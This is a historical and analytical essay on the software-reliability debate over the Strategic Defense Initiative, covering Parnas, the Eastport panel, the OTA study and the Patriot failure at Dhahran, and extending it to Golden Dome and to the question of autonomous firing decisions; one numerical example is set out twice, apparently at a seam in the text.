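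It recommended that SDIO begin with several small prototypes, each taking about 25 person-years, but acknowledged that a much larger system might develop problems that no prototype had shown. It also acknowledged that no law or formula could predict whether a large software project would succeed, so the final choice of design would depend partly on the judgement of experienced people. Parnas's critics had objected when he relied on experience in the same way.

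### McCarthy and the telephone network

John McCarthy, who had accused the critics of claiming too much authority, made a more general case in a letter dated 31 July 1985, which he wrote for members of Congress.

In the letter, McCarthy (1985) argued that engineers already had ways to make programs reliable for emergencies too dangerous to rehearse. They could prove parts of a program correct, have a computer check the proofs, and create simulated battles "more stressing than a real attack".

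His main example was AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching. He said it had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 connections between nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 connections for SDI, and had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on.

The letter was private, but McCarthy made part of the argument in public. He told readers of Neumann's digest in September that he had written to three congressmen at the suggestion of Robert Jastrow, a leading scientific defender of SDI. He had also repeated his objection to the critics at a press conference, where reporters asked him one question about it. McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985), a fuller text, survives as a draft in his computer files, with no sign that he published it.

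McCarthy's *Computing for SDI* (1985), another set of drafts, argued that the enemy's decoys would also depend on computer programs that were hard to debug, and that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack. The second point fits NSDD-119 better than it fits Reagan's speech. The Eastport panel likewise expected the first deployments only to make Soviet planners less certain of success.

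The telephone example is weaker than it looks. Barry Shein of Boston University wrote in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) that a friend who had worked on Bell's software in the 1970s had many stories of its failures. A caller who was cut off in Manhattan had no way of knowing that 25,000 other calls had dropped at the same moment, and dialled again. The network seemed reliable partly because its users could retry, which a missile defence could not count on. An engineer can easily make a simulation harsher by including more missiles than the Soviet Union owned, but this does not protect against a smaller attack that uses an unexpected trick.

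### How SDIO took up the idea

SDIO endorsed the Eastport report in a memorandum of 14 February 1986. SDIO agreed that battle management might be the "long pole in the tent", meaning the part that would delay everything else, and repeated the warning against adding the software last. Major Simon Worden, who had once expected AI to write and debug the programs, had already told an audience at Stanford in December 1985 that battle management could be done if the elements were independent.

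The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, was still using the idea in 1989. Its paper *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* defended SDI against a critical study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The paper argued that critics were attacking a centralised design that the Pentagon no longer favoured. Its example of a decentralised design was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would each carry a powerful computer and destroy missiles by crashing into them.

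The foundation also overstated the panel's evidence. It cited the 20 per cent figure as the penalty for a defence with no coordination at all, but the panel had calculated it for choosing targets in the boost phase and wanted to keep some coordination later in the flight.

### Parnas's answer

Parnas testified at the same Senate hearing as Cohen on 3 December 1985 and publicly debated members of the panel at MIT and Stanford. CPSR sponsored the MIT debate, in which Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum faced Seitz and Cohen. Seitz argued that engineers understood hierarchies well, that a hierarchy suited both the flow of information and the physical layout of the satellites, and that it divided the software into modules that people could build and test separately. Cohen suggested that the size of the software might become "an asset rather than a liability", according to Bowyer's *Video Review*.

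Bowyer later judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas, because Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it". That is a fair criticism of Seitz's speech, but it is a little unfair to the panel, whose written report gives testing as a main reason for choosing independent groups.

The sharper exchange came at Stanford on 19 December. Dave Caulkins, a CPSR member, described it in the Arms-Discussion Digest and warned that his account might be biased. Lipton, a former student of Parnas, agreed with many of his criticisms of the Fletcher design but took the panel's remedy to its limit by proposing no battle-management system at all. Each platform would have its own sensors, weapons and computers and would treat messages from the others only as advice, so one platform could even run software written by the KGB.

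Parnas replied that a collection of platforms is still a system, whatever its designers call it. Missile defence is so difficult, he argued, that the platforms would have to share all the information they could get, and would then no longer be independent. Lipton answered that a platform with enough computing power might manage without information about a target from neighbouring platforms.

Parnas also described a bank fraud in which someone made out a cheque for $38,000 that carried one bank's name and another bank's magnetic code. The two banks' machines passed it back and forth until people noticed, and by then the money was gone. Lipton pointed out that the banking system had not collapsed, but the story still counts against testing parts separately, because the thief had exploited a gap between two systems that might each have passed its own tests.

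The Eastport panel wanted all the groups to use a common set of communication rules, so an error in those rules could affect every group, whichever company had written its software. The companies would also work from much the same intelligence about Soviet decoys. If that intelligence was wrong, fifty different programs could make the same mistake.

Parnas applied the objection to the layers as well. He said nobody had shown that the layers would fail independently, and that they probably would not. In the Fletcher study's arithmetic, three layers that each let through 10 per cent of the warheads reaching them reduce 30,000 warheads to 30. If the first layer lets through 20 per cent, the other two face twice as many warheads. Sixty then get through if the other two layers' leakage stays at 10 per cent, and 240 if the extra load raises it to 20 per cent.

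None of this proves that the groups would fail together. Parnas claimed that nobody could know beforehand that they would not, and the panel had given a reason to hope that their failures would be independent but no way to measure that independence. Lin and Parnas both criticised the panel's position in the letters pages of *Science* in 1986. Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, replied that each critic was responding to his own concerns "according to his own crusade", and that proposing national policy had never been the panel's job.

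## Where the two sides parted, and what the evidence shows

The United States never built the defence that Parnas and the Eastport panel were arguing about, so events never settled their argument. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the programme's goal to stopping a limited strike of up to about 200 warheads. In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's Secretary of Defense, declared the Star Wars era over, renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and shifted its main effort to defence against shorter-range missiles. SDI had cost about $30 billion by then. The evidence on whether anyone could have trusted its software comes from studies of the plans, from smaller systems and from later progress in computing.

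### How good the defence had to be

Parnas took his standard from Reagan's speech. To make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", he wrote, the country would need "extremely high confidence" that the software would work when needed. The Eastport Study Group set a lower standard. It thought a defence built in 2000–2010 could be good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure an attack would succeed.

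The same software can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a shared fault disables the whole defence. A Soviet planner would still face a four-in-five chance of meeting a working defence, which might be enough to deter an attack. But an American president who had given up nuclear retaliation would be accepting a one-in-five chance of having no protection.

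SDIO sided with the panel. Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its advisory body on science, to study SDI, including its software. According to the OTA's *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), SDIO had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield and held that Reagan had not adopted it either. The OTA expected a first version, ready in the late 1990s at the earliest, to destroy from a few to "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads.

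Even under a lower standard, the software's task was not easy, because SDIO planned to use computing to get more protection from a thin defence. In an example from the OTA study, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of half the targets and three at each of the rest. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

In one example, an attacker aims one warhead at each of 500 targets and three at each of another 500, and the defense has 1,000 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. If the defense fires them at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through. About 250 of the targets facing one warhead survive, but only about 62 of those facing three, since all three must be stopped (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 500), for a total of about 312. If computers first work out where every warhead is heading, the defense can use 500 interceptors to save all the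 targets facing one warhead and the other 500 to save 166 of the rest. The same interceptors then save 666 targets, more than twice as many. But the computers would have to tell warheads from decoys, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) noted that nobody had yet proven the technology for this.

The choice of standard explains much of the dispute about deterrence, but not all of it. The OTA concluded that even with modest goals, the United States could not be highly confident that the software would avoid catastrophic failure. It added that Soviet planners would find the software just as hard to judge, which supports the panel's case as long as the attacker knows no more than the defender. If a spy learned of a fatal fault, Soviet planners would no longer face the uncertainty that was supposed to deter them.

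The lower standard also does not address CPSR's fear that a defence might fire by mistake. The OTA warned that an unsafe system might destroy a satellite, a space station or a shuttle, and this could happen even if the system had a modest purpose.

A similar narrowing has happened with Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The order called for a design that could defend against every kind of missile attack, including those by major powers. On 17 September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it was giving priority to defence against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office put the full system at $1.2 trillion over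 20 years, while Guetlein had priced the Pentagon's programme at $185 billion over ten.

### What tests could establish

Both Parnas and Charles Seitz of the Eastport panel advised the OTA, although neither was responsible for its conclusions. The OTA mostly agreed with Parnas about testing. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of expected performance, so that a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 or fewer. It judged the chance of such a failure in the system's first battle large enough to take seriously.

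This was a judgement from experience, and the OTA did not attach a number to it. It listed seven features that dependable large systems tend to have:

- people have used them heavily, and abused them;
- they work in a predictable environment;
- a failure costs little;
- their requirements are stable;
- they grew out of well-understood predecessors;
- their design is simple;
- their development was disciplined.

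SDI lacked the first five, and nobody could judge the last two before a design existed. Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence that was never used in combat, at least had stable requirements and predecessors that its engineers understood.

The telephone network, which McCarthy and Buchsbaum had offered as proof that huge programs can work, had all of the first five. People who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems told Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, even after rigorous tests. They estimated that the software initially had about one error per thousand lines. The network's record is good evidence that engineers can make a very large program dependable, but they did so by correcting it while it was in use.

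The OTA also found a weakness in the Eastport panel's compromise, under which battle groups would exchange only a little information. Procedures for exchanging a little data reliably are about as hard to design as those for exchanging a lot, so light coordination might save less work than the panel hoped. Complete independence would avoid the problem but require more complicated software on each platform.

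Using different software to protect against a shared error can also introduce new errors. On the space shuttle, four computers ran identical software and a fifth ran a different program as a backup. Before one early launch, the backup could not synchronise with the other four, and NASA postponed the flight.

SDIO officials replied that they could test adequately, and that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without testing either as a complete system. Safeguard also gives them some support. Engineers realised only when they tested its prototype that they had prepared it for the wrong set of faults. Because the design included a general method of handling faults, they could change the set within a few weeks by rewriting perhaps 10 per cent of the code.

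SDIO's spending matched its confidence in simulation. By June 1987 it had spent or planned to spend $276 million on battle management. About 28 per cent of that was for simulations and the technology to run them, while $2.5 million, or about 1 per cent, was for new methods of software engineering.

### The failure at Dhahran

Three years after the OTA study, a much smaller missile defence failed in a war. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to how the software handled time.

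After a Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the time since the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register, which made the stored value too small by about one part in a million.

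Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so its time was wrong by 0.3433 seconds. GAO's figures imply that a Scud travelled at roughly 2,000 metres a second, so the error moved the range gate by 687 metres. They also imply that the gate was only about 275 metres across, so the Scud was outside the area the computer was searching.

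That account is incomplete, because the prediction uses the difference between two times, and if both are slow by the same amount, the error should cancel. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained why it did not in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, published in July 1992. Programmers had adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles and added a more accurate way of converting the time, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places in the program that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an uncorrected time from a corrected one. Two radar pulses one second apart would have seemed to be 1.3433 seconds apart.

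On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 per cent, where the system loses its target, after about 20 hours. Officials did not calculate this because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have fixed the problem in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

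The case supports Parnas's point that repair in service is important. The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. During the conflict, it modified the software six times as it learned how Scuds behaved. SDI's programmers would have had no earlier attacks to learn from. The fault itself came from an incomplete improvement, which is a risk in any system that has to be updated to keep up with an enemy.

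The Patriot failure is weaker evidence that SDI would have failed. Patriot's program was much smaller than SDI's, the arithmetic was simple, and a test lasting a few days would have exposed the error. The Army ran an endurance test afterwards. Parnas had stressed that software can fail without warning between two successful tests, but the Patriot error grew steadily and the Israelis measured it. Eastport's plan to have different companies write the software for different groups might also have kept one programmer's mistake from affecting every battery. Skeel also noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when the software worked.

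Golden Dome's managers seem to have learned one of the Eastport panel's lessons, which was not to leave the software until last. The program's first large tests were designed to check the software and the links from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein made command and control the top priority for 2026. But he described it as a "glue layer" on top of the armed forces' other control systems, as Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* reports. That is close to the appliqué approach that the panel rejected.

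### AI, automatic programming and proof

DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. Its expert systems worked best as assistants to planners. One helped Pacific Fleet staff decide which ship to send when another became unavailable. The assistant for fighter pilots ran in a simulator but did not enter service. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the armed forces used DART, another planning tool funded by DARPA, to organise the movement of troops and supplies.

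These results are useful, but they are a long way from a program that copes with surprises in battle. The self-driving vehicle shows the difficulty best. Roland and Shiman describe how shadows, fresh asphalt, mud and low autumn sun glittering on the tarmac confused its vision system. This happened without anyone trying to deceive it. Parnas's scepticism about expert systems held up well.

Parnas was much less right about automatic programming. Major Worden's prediction that AI would write software sounded fanciful in 1985, but as of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Today's systems learn from examples rather than relying on rules collected from experts, so Parnas's criticism of rule-based AI does not apply to them directly. People can describe the result they want in ordinary language and get a working program. Parnas thought programs produced this way would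 usually be far too slow to be useful.

Methods for proving programs correct have also advanced. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, far longer than any program Parnas had seen proved. The proof took about 200,000 lines, or about 23 per line of code. Computers can now check proofs that run to millions of lines.

At seL4's ratio of proof to code, the ten million lines of code in the Fletcher study would need about 230 million lines of proof. That would still be a huge undertaking, but AI can help write the proof and a computer can check every step, so size alone is no longer a good reason to think the task impossible.

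The objection about specifications still holds. Mathematicians can state a theorem exactly before anyone proves it, and people can check that the short statement is the one they wanted, however long the proof is. Nobody can write a comparable statement for "destroy the warheads and ignore the decoys", because the enemy chooses what the decoys look like and can change them after the proof is finished. The OTA quoted the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who thought much of the essence of programming was "the debugging of the specification".

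Ordinary procurement has the same problem even when no enemy is causing it. In a later report on critical military software, GAO described ill-defined and changing requirements as a recurring problem. It cited an upgrade to the Cheyenne Mountain command centre that was running eight years late.

But the objection is narrower now than it was in 1985. Engineers can specify many properties without knowing anything about the enemy, for example that no weapon fires without permission, that a message arrives by its deadline, or that a clock stays accurate for a month. Trying to prove the last of these would have exposed the Patriot error. Verification could remove a large class of faults, but not those that depend on what an attacker does.

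AI might help with those too. It could invent far more attacks than the Eastport panel's red teams could have, and it could rewrite a program in minutes, where the Army needed days. But an enemy can use similar tools to design the decoys. And a program rewritten halfway through a 30-minute attack would go into use with hardly any testing, which is a version of the problem Parnas raised.

### Who decides when to fire

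Much of people's trust in critical systems rests on the operators. The OTA gave nuclear power stations, underground railways and autopilots as examples, but noted that a missile defence would leave little time for anyone to step in. The senators who questioned Cooper in 1984 had worried about this.

Officials now discuss the matter more openly. In August 2025 Defense One (2025) reported a proposal from Dan Wald, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve each shot, while a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, went further that month, arguing that defence against massed missiles requires machines that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

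The Army has described a more gradual approach. According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Major General Frank Lozano said the Army would first define what operators do at each terminal and then the data they rely on. This is a sensible way to automate familiar work, but it helps less with boost-phase interception from orbit, which no operator has ever carried out.

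Guetlein's answer is to let the armed forces choose how much to automate, which he told Defense Daily could range "from none to fully automated". On 14 September 2026 he said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but think the hardest question is still open. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns what makes the system change its setting. They want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them long before anyone needs them. Their model is Israel's civil-defence service, which sends warnings within seconds without a human in the chain. The comparison makes automated interception look a little safer than it is, because a false warning sends people to shelters, while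 a false interception could destroy another country's rocket.

Setting rules in advance is a real form of control. Commanders have always given orders for situations in which nobody will have time to consult them, and a person who sets the rules and arms the system remains responsible for it. But the rules provide control only to the extent that they fit what happens, so the missing specification is a problem here too. For example, an officer who approves the rule "fire on any missile launched from this area" has not decided what the software will count as a missile.

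The adjustable setting also depends on a period of rising danger in which officials can change it. Golden Dome's first stage is supposed to guard against a surprise attack on the country's leaders. Such an attack would come while the system was in its peacetime setting and would target the people with the authority to change it. If officials leave the system ready to fire on its own in case of such an attack, they give up the peacetime control that Guetlein described.
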